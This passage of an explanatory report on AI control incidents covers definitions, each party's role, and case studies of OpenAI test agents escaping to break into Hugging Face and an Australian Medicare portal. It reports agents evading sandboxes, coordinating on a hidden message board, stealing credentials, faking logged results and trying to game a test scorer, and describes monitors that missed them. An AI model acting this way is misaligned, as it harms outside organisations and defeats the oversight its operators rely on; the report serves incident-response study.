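# The first hours of a serious AI incident: who must tell whom, and who can stop the system

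## What counts as a serious AI incident, and who has a part in the first hours?

Broadly, an AI incident is an event in which an AI system harms someone or nearly does. Incident response is the work of containing such an event, limiting the damage and recovering from it. Computer security teams have done this work for decades, mostly against human attackers. It took a new form in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies disclosed that their AI agents had escaped test environments and broken into the systems of real organisations. (An agent is an AI model with software tools, such as a web browser, that let it carry out a long task with little supervision. Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models.) Nobody has a firm count of these escapes. Many of the companies' own researchers think there may have been hundreds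 or even thousands that summer, according to Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*.

Several parties each hold some of the facts about such an event. The developer has a record of what its agent did, and the organisation the agent broke into has traces of the intrusion. A cloud provider, which rents out the computers the agent ran on, may have seen odd traffic, and a government agency may have heard from a second victim. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) concludes that no single country or actor can easily cover every step from spotting a risk to responding to it. Responders therefore spend a good part of the first hours finding out who else has information.

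### Control incidents, near misses and cyberattacks

People who study AI incidents don't agree on what one is. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries that sets policy standards, counts events in which an AI system leads to actual harm: injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of rights, or damage to property, communities or the environment. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue, also includes events that nearly caused harm. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) compare these definitions in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* and point out that the choice affects what companies monitor and what gets investigated later. Reporting laws use narrower definitions.

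*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (October 2026) gives the most precise definition so far of an incident in which AI agents exceed their limits. Three US bodies published it as a set of ten voluntary practices for companies that train or test advanced agents: the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes technical standards; the National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence agency; and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps defend civilian networks. It defines an "SI control incident", or more plainly an AI control incident, as an event in which one or more agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the policies, controls or security measures their operator relies on to define the task or maintain human oversight. "SI" stands for "super intelligence", the US government's current term for advanced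 AI.

In that definition, "uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an attacker directed the action. If an outsider plants text that hijacks the agent (a prompt injection), the agencies treat the result as instructed, and so not primarily a control incident. The limits can be implicit, so an agent can breach them by emailing the police even if the company never wrote a rule against it. The action need not harm an outsider or involve hacking. The agencies' own examples include moving physical machinery and making unauthorised payments. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) recounts how one of Anthropic's models, working on what should have been a practice form, filed 20 incomplete visa applications on the US State Department's live website. The department said nobody had compromised its systems, but the episode still looks like a control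 incident.

A near miss is an event that presented a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident but did not become one. For example, an engineer might discover that a test machine has had an open internet connection for a week, then find from the logs that no agent used it. The same gap may still exist on forty other machines. Other high-risk industries collect such cases systematically, but in July 2026 Sidhu and colleagues reported finding no widely adopted equivalent for AI.

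NIST's *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cyber Risk Management* (2025) takes its definition of the older term, "cybersecurity incident", from US law: an event that actually or imminently endangers, without lawful authority, the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information or of a computer system. The definition also covers violations of security policy. The October guidance distinguishes a control incident, whose source is an AI system, from a cybersecurity incident, whose target is a system or information, though one event can be both.

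Suppose a developer asks an agent to probe the network of a mock company set up for the test, but engineers have left an internet connection open by mistake. The agent comes across a real haulage firm with a similar name and logs in to its server. The developer has a control incident because nobody told the agent to go there, and the haulage firm has a cybersecurity incident because an intruder is in its system.

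Now suppose criminals trick one of the developer's engineers into giving up a password, and copy the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. The developer is the victim of a cyberattack in which the model did nothing. The developer is still the victim of a cyberattack if the criminals also hide an instruction in a document, and an agent reads it and sends them the engineer's files. In that case the agent has exceeded its operator's limits, but at an attacker's direction.

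In another kind of incident, misuse, a customer with an ordinary paid account orders an agent to steal patient records from a clinic, and the agent does so. The agent followed the customer's instructions, and the developer's own systems are intact, but the clinic has a cybersecurity incident. If the agent then breaks into the clinic's bank, which the customer never mentioned, the misuse may also involve a control incident.

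In the first hour, the haulage firm and the clinic see much the same thing, a stranger logging in from a rented server. The cases differ in what somebody told the agent to do, and only the people who hold the agent's records can look that up.

Even officials have only recently drawn this distinction. At a NIST workshop in May 2026, Raunak and Cihon proposed two categories in *AI Incident Management* (2026): attacks on AI, and harm from AI "misuse or malfunction". The haulage firm and the clinic would both have fallen into the second. Separating the categories is useful because security reporting, as *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) observes, assumes a malicious attacker and treats the operator of the attacked system as the injured party. A form built on that assumption includes questions about the attacker, but the haulage case has no attacker, and the company with the most to report is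 the one whose system did the damage.

### Who holds which facts

The table gives a typical starting position for each party. Real cases vary, and one organisation can fill two of these roles.

| Party | What it knows at the start | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | The agent's task, its logs and often its written reasoning | Which outside systems the agent reached, and what it changed there |
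| Outside tester | How it set up the test, and its own records of the run | The developer's logs, and someone with authority to stop the agent |
| Business customer running the agent | The tools and permissions it granted, and what its users saw | Whether the fault lies in the model or in its own set-up |
| Cloud provider | Which account rented the machines, and unusual traffic across accounts | What the customer meant the machines to do, and authority to step in |
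| Affected party | Damage to its own systems, with times and network addresses | Who is behind it, whether it has stopped, what left the building |
| Cyber agency | Reports from other victims, and known attack patterns | Technical details early enough to warn others |
| AI institute | How similar models behave in tests | Logs and model access, to judge whether it could happen again |
| Regulator | The legal duties, and earlier reports | A formal notice, and the date on which the company became aware |
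| Police | Complaints from victims | Intact evidence, and whether there is a human suspect |

The developer seems to be in the strongest position. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) explains that developers and the companies that deploy agents hold system information and chains of thought (the working notes a model writes on its way to an answer) that other people cannot see, so a report from outside will lack them. But developers may not have read the logs they hold. Chris Painter, president of the testing organisation METR, told Congress in October 2026 that frontier developers rely almost entirely on other AI systems to monitor their models during tests, because of the volume of data. Automated monitors miss things. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of incidents in generative AI cloud services in which humans, rather than monitors, reported 38.3%. That figure comes from services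 in ordinary operation and may not apply to agents under test, but it suggests that a developer should expect to learn of some incidents from people outside the company.

Those strangers need somewhere to send it. In 2025, NIST advised every organisation to give outsiders a way to report incidents, and gave the example of a caller who claims that one of the organisation's systems is attacking the caller's own. The October guidance repeats the advice for AI companies. SANS, a cybersecurity training organisation, addresses companies that could be affected. It asks whether their response plans cover a breach caused by a vendor's internal test, including "who to call, what to request, and what you owe customers". Even a good plan of this kind helps only if the affected company knows the vendor. The haulage firm in the example has no contract with the developer and may never have heard of it.

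Outside testers may run the test that goes wrong or come in afterwards to examine it. Johnson reports that critics argue Anthropic and OpenAI rely too heavily on a few small organisations, such as METR and Redwood Research, for this work, and ask why the companies don't use established incident response firms. Cloud providers can sometimes detect malicious activity before their customers do, because they can compare events across many accounts. NIST says contracts should define when providers may act on a customer's behalf.

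The public bodies differ mainly in their powers. A cyber agency warns and assists, an AI institute tests models, and only some bodies can demand a report. The US AI institute, which is part of NIST, had no mandate to require incident reports when *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) appeared in July. The roles of the private parties are also unsettled. More than 400 people attended NIST's workshop in May, but in November NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) still listed the responsibilities of developers, deployers and users as future work.

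### Sharing, reporting and responding

Much of the confusion about who should tell whom comes from using one word for several activities. At the same workshop, Chris Meserole, who directs the Frontier Model Forum, an industry-supported non-profit, distinguished three of them. His slides, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), describe information sharing as a continuing exchange of safety knowledge among developers, researchers, governments and civil society, for prevention. Incident reporting is a formal notice to a designated authority that a qualifying incident has occurred. It runs one way, usually from company to government, within a set time, for oversight. Incident response happens in real time and in both directions between the company's own teams and the affected parties, to stop the harm and repair it.

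In the haulage case, calling the firm to give it the agent's network addresses counts as response, filing with a regulator counts as reporting, and sending rival developers a note a week later about the kind of gap that let the agent out counts as sharing. Under this scheme, a developer could file a flawless report on time while the haulage firm still did not know who was in its server.

In the slides, Meserole also warns against designing sharing schemes that accidentally trigger reporting duties, setting deadlines too short for thorough analysis, and assuming that a duty to report can substitute for the ability to respond. The warning about deadlines deserves some caution, since the Forum's backers are the companies that would have to meet them. The last warning is harder to dispute, because a regulator that has been notified still cannot revoke the agent's passwords.

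### Five moments

To compare cases, it helps to fix the same points in each.

1. Occurrence, when the agent takes the action.
2. Detection, when somebody first notices that something is wrong.
3. Attribution, when somebody establishes which system did it, and whose.
4. Notice, when the affected parties and the authorities learn of it from those responsible. These can be two separate dates.
5. Public disclosure.

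They don't always come in this order, and different parties reach them at different times. If a developer finds its agent's misstep in its own logs, detection and attribution happen at almost the same time. If the affected party notices first, it may spend days treating an AI agent as a human intruder. OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company whose website hosts AI models, had to discover that they were dealing with the same incident. Occurrence can also last months, as with the visa forms, which were submitted between May and August.

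The gaps matter because each has its own remedy. In July 2026 an Anthropic model under test sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. By Hoefer's account, Anthropic detected it in late September and the police department heard in early October. The police complained of a delay of about two months. Most of that delay came before detection, when a legal deadline that starts once a company becomes aware of an incident would not yet have begun. Better monitoring might have shortened the delay.

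### Why containment, evidence and notice compete

Once a developer knows something is wrong, it has to stop the agent, keep the evidence and tell people at the same time, and these tasks interfere with each other.

Stopping the agent can destroy the record of what it was doing. James Perry, who heads incident response at the security company CrowdStrike, described AI infrastructure as "ephemeral" and "often unlogged" in his abstract for the May workshop (NIST, *Speakers, Presenters, Panelists*, 2026). The October guidance recommends running agents on single-use machines where possible. This gives an agent fewer places to hide anything, but evidence disappears with the machine unless someone has arranged to copy the logs elsewhere. Leaving the agent running to watch it is also risky. NIST warns that deliberately delaying action against a human intruder can be dangerous because the intruder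 may gain more access or reach other systems, and there is no obvious reason why an agent would be safer to watch.

*AI Security Priorities* (2026) lists containment steps a provider might have to take, including cutting off customers' access to a model, rolling back to an earlier version and restricting what agents can do. Any of these may break products that other businesses have built on the model, so the decision tends to go to senior executives. Under the October guidance, they should be personally involved in pausing and restarting work, after being briefed on the risks. The briefing also takes time, and the person best able to give it is probably the engineer who is reading the logs.

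Notifying the haulage firm depends on the same engineer, because the firm will ask which machines the agent touched, what it copied and whether it has gone, and the answers have to come from the evidence. Waiting for complete answers leaves the firm exposed, but a developer that calls within the hour will get some details wrong. Lawyers also slow disclosure because, as Hoefer points out, a candid account of what failed and when the company knew could be as useful to a plaintiff or a prosecutor as to anyone trying to prevent the next incident. One partial answer is staged reporting, which cyber rules already use. The developer sends a short early warning first and a fuller account later.

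Few people can do this work. Robert Saul, who runs the Amazon Web Services team that helps cloud customers through security incidents, noted in his workshop abstract that recovery requires machine-learning engineers who may never have taken part in an incident response. Saul (2026) advises companies to draw up a decision tree before an incident, setting out what they can isolate without breaking the services customers use and the consequences of doing nothing.

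## How did OpenAI and Hugging Face find out they had the same incident?

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face. For a week after the break-in ended, neither company knew whose agents had done it. Both have since published accounts, which together show almost day by day what each company knew and whom it told. The details of OpenAI's side come mainly from the technical report it released on 26 August.

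| Date (2026) | Hugging Face | OpenAI | What passed between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11–13 July | Intruders spread through its servers | Does not know its agents are out | Nothing |
| 16 July | Has contained the intrusion and knows that AI agents carried it out | Still unaware of its own part | Hugging Face's public notice |
| 17 July | Still does not know whose agents they were | Worries that it may be a victim | OpenAI asks whether the breach touched its data |
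| 19 July | No known change | Finds agents attacking its own research systems | Nothing |
| 20 July | Recognises the evidence OpenAI describes | Links its agents to the breach | OpenAI reports leaked credentials, and Hugging Face has already replaced two |

### A weekend inside Hugging Face

The test was ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measure how well a model can break into software. To see the models' full ability, OpenAI ran it without some of its usual safeguards, on machines it meant to keep off the internet. Two models took part in the intrusion. Most of the damage came from a research model that OpenAI never planned to release and that only a small number of its staff used. The other was GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use.

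Some of the tasks may have been impossible. None of OpenAI's models had ever solved 198 of them, and agents stuck on those tasks looked for ways to cheat. They left messages for one another on an internal server that supplied software packages, and they reached the internet through the same server. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, counted roughly 1,200 agents on this improvised message board, of which about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. (Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research.)

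According to OpenAI's reconstruction, the agents first got internal data out of Hugging Face at 04:38 UTC on Saturday 11 July and ran their first command on one of its servers that afternoon. By Monday they had run code on 41 of its production servers, collected passwords for several of its systems and downloaded four private code repositories. Nobody at OpenAI noticed. The company's automated monitors, which read its models' chains of thought, did not cover this test.

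Hugging Face noticed the intrusion early in the week of 13 July. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), a language model that helps sort the company's security alerts connected several signals and flagged the intrusion. Staff closed the way in, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials, then started replacing others as a precaution. They also brought in outside forensic specialists and reported the intrusion to law enforcement. Fox Business' *OpenAI didn't realize its agent was responsible for hack for a week* identifies the agency as the FBI.

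As one of its repairs, Hugging Face changed its alerting system so that a serious signal now reaches a responder within minutes "any day of the week". The intruders had spread over a weekend, so slow weekend cover may have contributed, though Hugging Face doesn't say so explicitly.

### The investigators' tools

The investigators had more than 17,000 recorded actions to review. They first gave the logs to commercial frontier models, but the providers' safety filters blocked the requests. The logs were full of real attack commands, and the filters couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker.

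The team switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run on their own machines. Hugging Face estimates that the analysis then took hours instead of the usual days. Running the model in-house also kept the attackers' data, and the passwords in it, from leaving the company. GLM-5.2 is Chinese, and Sherman (2026), in *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence*, remarks that a US model attacked a US company, which used a Chinese model in its defence.

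Hugging Face advises other defenders to choose and check such a model before they need one, and adds that it isn't arguing against safety filters. The advice seems sound, but few victims could follow it as quickly as Hugging Face, whose business is hosting open models. The haulage firm in the earlier example would probably have neither the hardware nor anyone who knew how to set up the model.

Another answer is OpenAI's "trusted access" programme, which lets approved security teams use its models' cyber abilities. OpenAI announced on 21 July that it had added Hugging Face to the programme, but by then Hugging Face had done much of the work without it. A company would have to join before an attack for the programme to help in the first hours.

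### From a customer's question to a match

When Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on Thursday 16 July, it said that autonomous AI agents had carried out all of it and that it did not know which model powered them. It suggested either a commercial model whose safeguards somebody had defeated or an open-weight model with no restrictions. Both explanations assume that an attacker had chosen the model. The post doesn't mention the possibility that there was no attacker, which would have been an odd guess, since OpenAI describes this as the first known case of its kind.

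OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, as a customer, to ask whether the breach had affected its data. This was probably the best chance to connect the two cases early. Hugging Face later told OpenAI that it had found the network name of OpenAI's own package server during its investigation. OpenAI does not say when Hugging Face's analysts first saw the name, or whether they recognised it. If they already had it on 17 July, exchanging technical details could have connected the cases three days sooner, although a customer's question about its data would not normally lead to such an exchange.

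At 12:03 UTC on Sunday 19 July, a security tool at OpenAI flagged odd use of identity credentials on the package server. Responders traced the activity to ExploitGym and found that agents had been breaking into OpenAI's own research systems. They did not yet see a connection with Hugging Face.

The companies discovered the link during OpenAI's clean-up. The agents had been storing stolen material in somebody's account on an outside storage service, which OpenAI calls "Organization 1". OpenAI's responders preserved and searched the files from that account. On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials there and asked Hugging Face to change them. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them because an intruder had stolen them. It also recognised the storage account and OpenAI's server name. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) gives the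 same sequence, based on a talk by OpenAI staff at the Black Hat security conference on 5 August.

The match was possible because someone kept a copy of the files when OpenAI removed them from public view, and someone called the owner of the credentials before OpenAI understood how they had got there. A developer that waited for a full account before calling would have missed the fact that only Hugging Face could supply. OpenAI told Hugging Face the same day that its own agents were probably responsible, and told the public on 21 July.

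In that first announcement, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its security team had discovered the anomalous activity internally. That is true of the alert on 19 July, but the announcement leaves out that Hugging Face helped OpenAI learn what the activity had done to Hugging Face.

### Ten days of containment

OpenAI's responders began stopping the active ExploitGym runs at 17:37 UTC on 19 July, about five and a half hours after the alert. During that time, agents had read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for sensors belonging to OpenAI's security monitoring tool. In the first hours of 20 July, responders ended six groups of processes that the agents had started, removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created, and disabled 311 repositories (folders) on the package server that had served as the message board. Later that day, they blocked ExploitGym from running at all, cut off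 outbound network access for research jobs of this kind, and began removing the package server from that environment.

After the test stopped, the research model was still in use elsewhere in the company. By 23 July, staff had reported shutting down all work involving the model's family, and OpenAI had locked down the weights. On 25 July, OpenAI stopped all training and use of the model and of models derived from it. On 29 July, it found and shut down one more checkpoint (a saved copy of a model) from the same family, which was still running with little traffic.

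A day before that last discovery, OpenAI had told the public that it had deactivated and encrypted the research prototype and restricted access to it. That may have been accurate for that particular model, but a related model was running, apparently without the company's knowledge. When a company says it has shut a system down, it may therefore be referring only to the copies it has found so far. OpenAI doesn't explain why the shutdown came in stages. One likely reason is that it had no way to stop everything at once. In August it was still developing tools that could find and halt tests across the company by the type of job or agent.

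OpenAI also slowed work on other models. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, reported on 18 August that the company had paused some training for two weeks and that its largest planned reinforcement learning runs (training by trial and reward) remained on hold. OpenAI did this partly because of the incident and partly because it had separately concluded that Astra, a model then in development, posed a "Critical" cybersecurity risk, a level at which its own policy required a pause.

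### What OpenAI had seen since May

Before the break-in, agents had already found new uses for the package server. On 12 May, an agent in a training run could not find a file it needed, so it left a note on the server asking whether another agent had it. Other agents found the note and started leaving their own. By 26 May, agents were also using the server to reach the internet.

Around that time, an internal team noticed an agent using the message board and instances of unauthorized internet access, and work continued. OpenAI does not name the team in its report or say whom the team told.

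On 27 June a security tool raised an alert because something in the research environment was scanning the network. Responders correctly traced the scanning to an ExploitGym test and worked out that agents were using the package server both as a message board and to move through the network. The on-call staff then advised that there was no need to stop the test.

OpenAI doesn't give their reasons. One possible reason is that, in a test of hacking ability, agents scanning a network may look like they are doing their job. But the message board should have been harder to explain as part of the test, because OpenAI had meant these agents to work separately.

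The agents had gained administrator control of the package server the day before that alert. Late on 4 July they crashed it by overloading it. Responders who came to repair it on 5 July found an account that no employee had set up and other signs of a serious compromise. They took the server offline, preserved its storage, revoked the agents' credentials and built a replacement without the flaw that had let the agents take over. Cyber tests resumed on 7 July. Shortly after midnight UTC on 8 July, less than 47 hours after the new server came online, agents were on the internet again by another route. Later that day they had a new message board.

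This third warning did lead to action, and the responders competently fixed what they took to be the problem, a compromised server. They replaced it and closed the hole. The bigger problem was the agents, which had spent weeks looking for ways out and would now look for another. Replacing the server also wiped the message board, removing the most visible sign of cooperation between agents from the live system.

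According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for detection and response did not know at that point that the message board existed, or what the agents' communication meant. Two groups of their colleagues had already seen it, including OpenAI's on-call responders, who saw it a week earlier.

### Why nobody escalated, and what OpenAI is changing

OpenAI's main explanation is that the behaviour did not fit into a single category. A security team looks for intruders, and an alignment team studies whether models pursue the goals their developers intend. Agents leaving each other notes on a package server concern both teams, but may look minor to each. OpenAI concludes that recognising such behaviour can require specialists from several teams, and that it had to make clearer who is responsible for a concern and who may decide to stop the work.

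That fits the facts of late May reasonably well. It's less convincing for 27 June, when one set of responders could see the scanning, the message board and the test at once. They lacked a rule that classed this combination as serious, or possibly the confidence to interrupt a test on their own judgement.

OpenAI accepted slightly different amounts of blame in two documents published the same day. In the technical report, it writes that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". In the blog post *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), it writes that they "should" have, and also admits to weaknesses in how it escalated early warnings.

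Its remedy is to add misalignment (models acting against their developers' intentions) to its existing AI Safety Incident Response Plan. A new protocol will define which behaviours staff must escalate, how severe each one is, and which teams must take part. It will also specify who has authority to pause or end the activity, isolate systems, coordinate notice to affected parties, and approve a restart. In August, much of this was still planned.

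OpenAI now runs chain-of-thought monitors on its strongest models during training and tests in which they use tools. The system is meant to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. For the most severe alerts, it pages people at any hour, and OpenAI expects them to pause the work if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. A person still has to make that pause, but OpenAI was working on a way to end a test automatically when nobody answers.

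OpenAI says that its current monitors would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate is probably too favorable, since the company improved its monitoring after studying this incident. An earlier page also might not have helped, because an alert on 27 June had reached people who understood much of it.

The more useful change is therefore that a severe alert stops the test under the new rule unless somebody can show that it's false. In June, the test continued unless somebody saw a reason to stop it. The June alert was not false, so the new rule would have stopped the test if the alert had counted as severe, which depends on thresholds that OpenAI was writing in August.

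### When everyone else heard

JFrog, which makes the package server's software, Artifactory, was the first outsider to hear anything. OpenAI reported a flaw to it on 6 July, two days before the agents' second escape, and reported more after 19 July. JFrog's *Fast Remediation Is the New Trust Model* (2026), published on 27 July, praises OpenAI for disclosing the flaws immediately and says JFrog has released a fix and told customers who run their own copies to upgrade.

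"Immediately" is fair if measured from when the responders understood the problem. But agents had been using that flaw since 26 June, and had been getting out through the software in other ways since May. If the team that noticed the forbidden internet access in late May had traced how it worked, JFrog might have been able to protect its other customers weeks earlier.

The involvement of Modal, a cloud provider, took longer to emerge. From 9 July, the agents used an application that one of Modal's customers had left open to anyone on the internet. Modal's technology chief, Akshat Bubna, confirmed the customer's involvement to reporters on 28 July, according to Axios' *OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing* (2026). He was responding to a technical account that Hugging Face had published the day before. Modal maintains in *A note on the Hugging Face agent incident* that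 nobody compromised its platform. Whether the platform was compromised affects what a cloud provider could have noticed. OpenAI's report gives no date for when OpenAI told Modal or the customer.

On 28 July OpenAI disclosed that agents had also used leaked credentials to get into four accounts on four other services as part of the incident, and a few more during other tests. It said it would continue to notify the services' owners. Some may have waited more than a week after 20 July to hear, though it's hard to be sure without the notification dates.

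Hugging Face had reported an unknown intruder to the police by 16 July, the first report to any authority that either company has described. OpenAI's report includes a timeline that gives the agents' actions to the minute, but the timeline has no entry for telling a government. *White House monitors OpenAI's rogue AI incident*, from the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, quotes a White House official as saying that Michael Kratsios, the president's technology adviser, was briefed on OpenAI's disclosure.

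Other officials had to ask for information. On 31 July, House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026) requested a briefing, concerned that OpenAI had failed to detect the activity as it happened. In August, according to CyberScoop, 15 state attorneys general wrote to demand more details, and Alabama's attorney general issued a subpoena.

The public learned what had happened in stages, and some later accounts corrected earlier ones. On 21 July OpenAI called the more capable model "pre-release", but a week later it said it had never intended to release the model. The first announcement also described the agents as breaking in to steal test answers. Wijk and colleagues concluded in August that the agents had already mostly worked out how to produce the answers, and wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could make it accept answers they had got by cheating.

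None of these errors did Hugging Face much harm, and waiting until every detail was right would have delayed the announcement to the end of August.

### The outside review

OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to examine how the agents had behaved, and the parties agreed terms on 29 July. The three reviewers had planned to work at OpenAI's offices for two days but worked there for six, as OpenAI invited them back twice when gaps in the data became apparent. They took no payment but used roughly $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for the analysis.

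The agreement limited the reviewers to seven questions. Six resembled ones they had earlier proposed for such investigations, and covered which models took part, what instructions the agents had, what the agents did and why, whether they hid their actions and whether they worked together. OpenAI added the seventh, on whether the design of ExploitGym had contributed to the incident.

OpenAI also set the dates, 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the data came from 7 July or later. The reviewers could describe the general scope and terms of their work, but OpenAI could remove anything else that wasn't already public. The reviewers could say whether it had removed anything important, and they reported no important cuts except the ones they marked. One of those concerns how OpenAI trained and used the research model.

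Within those limits, they saw about 1,300 records of agents' work, including the raw chains of thought, and some 1.2 million entries from the message board. They believe they had a bit over 90% of the relevant agents' activity on the board. They also spoke at some length with nine OpenAI researchers. They could ask for data but couldn't fetch it from OpenAI's systems themselves, and they couldn't question the research model. OpenAI told them that its own researchers couldn't either, presumably because it had locked the weights away on 23 July to contain the model.

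The records also lacked times for individual actions, so the reviewers had to reconstruct them. In about 7% of the records, agents had faked some of the logged results of their own commands. The reviewers found only small, obvious tests of such faking and could not rule out subtler cases. There was far too much material for three people to read, so they relied heavily on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation. Those agents made mistakes that the reviewers sometimes took a while to catch. Wijk and colleagues didn't notice the model lying, but were not confident that they would have noticed if it had. They still judge that the work would have been impossible in the available time without the model.

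In a letter to OpenAI, Representative Greg Casar objected that six days of supervised access for "hand-picked investigators" was no substitute for releasing the evidence. He also criticised the narrow range of dates under review, which matters more for the missed warnings because the period began after the events of May. It did include the decisions of 27 June and 5 July, but the agreement excluded OpenAI's safeguards, its investigation and its planned repairs, and none of the seven questions concerned what staff knew or whom they told.

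CrowdStrike also checked key findings, but OpenAI had retained it to assist the company's lawyers. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, notes that OpenAI's account contains less technical evidence than Hugging Face's. The explanation of why the work continued after 27 June therefore comes from OpenAI alone, and in August the company was still reviewing the practices behind that decision.

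## How long did other affected organisations wait to be told?

Hugging Face caught its intruders within days. Most of the other organisations that AI agents reached in 2026 seem to have noticed nothing, or nothing they could connect with an AI company, until the company told them. How long they waited depended on how soon the company went through its own records and what it did after finding something.

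In the table, "detection" is the date on which the developer or tester found the event.

| Case (2026) | Occurrence | Detection | Notice to affected party | Public disclosure | Main source of delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, fourth hacking incident | January | August | Unknown, but by 9 September | 9 September | Late detection |
| Anthropic, first three hacking incidents | April onwards | 24 July | 27 July, with one organisation still out of reach on 30 July | 30 July | Late detection, then trouble reaching one organisation |
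| Anthropic, visa applications | One in May, 19 in August | Unknown | Unknown | By 11 October | Probably late detection |
| OpenAI, Medicare statistics portal | 18 June (19 June in Australia) | By 12 August | 10 September | 23 September | Late detection, then a choice to finish investigating |
| Anthropic, Philadelphia police tip | 18 July | Late September | Early October | 9 October | Late detection |
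| UK AI Security Institute's test of an Anthropic model | July | Unknown | Unknown | By 9 September | Unclear |
| Google, Gemini in three companies | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | By September | Unclear |

Where the dates are clear, most of the wait came before the developer detected the incident. In the Medicare case, OpenAI's security team recorded the break-in about 55 days after it happened, and the company sent its email 84 days after the break-in. Anthropic took about three months to find its April incidents and then three days to send the notices. Uncertainty about who was responsible delayed OpenAI and Hugging Face, but it hardly mattered in these cases because the developers found the events in their own logs.

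### The Medicare statistics portal

In June, OpenAI asked an experimental model to find out how much the Australian government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in Victorian communities. The model ran without the full safeguards of OpenAI's public products. According to OpenAI's account, quoted in *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (Gibson, 2026), the model had trouble getting the figure and found a way into non-public parts of the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, which belongs to the agency Services Australia. It ran commands and read internal files there while still looking for the figure. OpenAI has found no evidence that the model reached anyone's medical records.

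After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI started a review of old tests and found the break-in. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) sets out the times recorded in almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government later tabled in parliament. OpenAI's security team had documented the event by 12 August, and OpenAI emailed Services Australia at 2.42 am Canberra time on 10 September.

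OpenAI chose to wait the four weeks in between. Its *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), published on 28 September, apologises for both the access and the response. In *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization*, Smalley and Greig (2026) report that the company said it had wanted to give the government a full account, and conceded that it "should have shared preliminary findings sooner". Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, gave an Australian parliamentary inquiry the same reason on 6 October. According to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026), he added that OpenAI had learned "it is better to inform even with partial information". Kwon attributed the delay to wanting more facts rather than to workload, although OpenAI was searching billions of runs and by October had told more than 100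 organisations about incidents involving misaligned agents.

Even with the extra month, the notice was inaccurate. According to the email to Services Australia, OpenAI's review had found no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, but the public statement at the end of September lists credentials among the things the model retrieved. An agency that trusted the email would have had less reason to change its passwords.

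The security hole in the government server also stayed open. It let outsiders run commands without an account or password. The tabled documents first mention repair work on 14 September, so anyone else who found the hole in the month after 12 August could have used it. A two-line message in August naming the page would have let the agency take it offline. OpenAI had given Hugging Face that kind of early warning in July.

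### An inbox that staff read once a day

OpenAI sent its email to an address that Services Australia keeps for cybersecurity tips from the public. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, objected to OpenAI using a generic inbox as its only channel. He was largely right. The address was a reasonable place to report a software flaw, but OpenAI was reporting a break-in that its own model had carried out, and it described the matter as a "security vulnerability".

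Services Australia's security team found OpenAI's email in a daily sweep on the afternoon of Friday 11 September, almost 36 hours after it arrived. Staff began checking whether the flaw was real on Monday 14 September. On Tuesday they confirmed it and told the Australian Signals Directorate, the government's cyber and signals intelligence agency. The prime minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard nine days after the email arrived. OpenAI had offered a briefing in that email, but Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), drawing on the Guardian, reports that Services Australia first contacted the company for details on 22 September. Albanese announced the breach the next day.

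Trouble over whom to call delayed the news reaching senior officials by more than a week. OpenAI may have had a better channel. Richard Marles, then acting prime minister, met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, earlier in September, and said afterwards that Altman had not mentioned the breach. Kwon accepted at the inquiry that OpenAI should use channels that reach several parts of government.

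Albanese criticised how long disclosure had taken (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*). Jo Briskey, who chairs the inquiry, called the incident "utterly unacceptable". Albanese's complaint is fair for the 84 days before OpenAI's email, but the government was mostly responsible for the 13 days after it, when its staff worried that OpenAI might go public before they were ready. Kwon agreed that the breach might never have been discovered if OpenAI had not written. A company that had never looked through its old tests would not have had to apologise, which is a real weakness of relying on developers to volunteer such news.

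OpenAI's review found activity at three other Australian bodies: the New South Wales crime statistics bureau, the Victorian health department, and the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, which publishes national health data. Smalley and Greig report that the institute's case did not meet OpenAI's threshold for disclosure, because the activity "seemed consistent with public access". That describes the data the agents obtained, but OpenAI's statement also mentions separate, failed attempts to get around the institute's access controls. Most organisations would want to hear about a failed break-in, and in Information Age's timeline, this one led the agent to try the Medicare portal instead.

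### Three days at Anthropic

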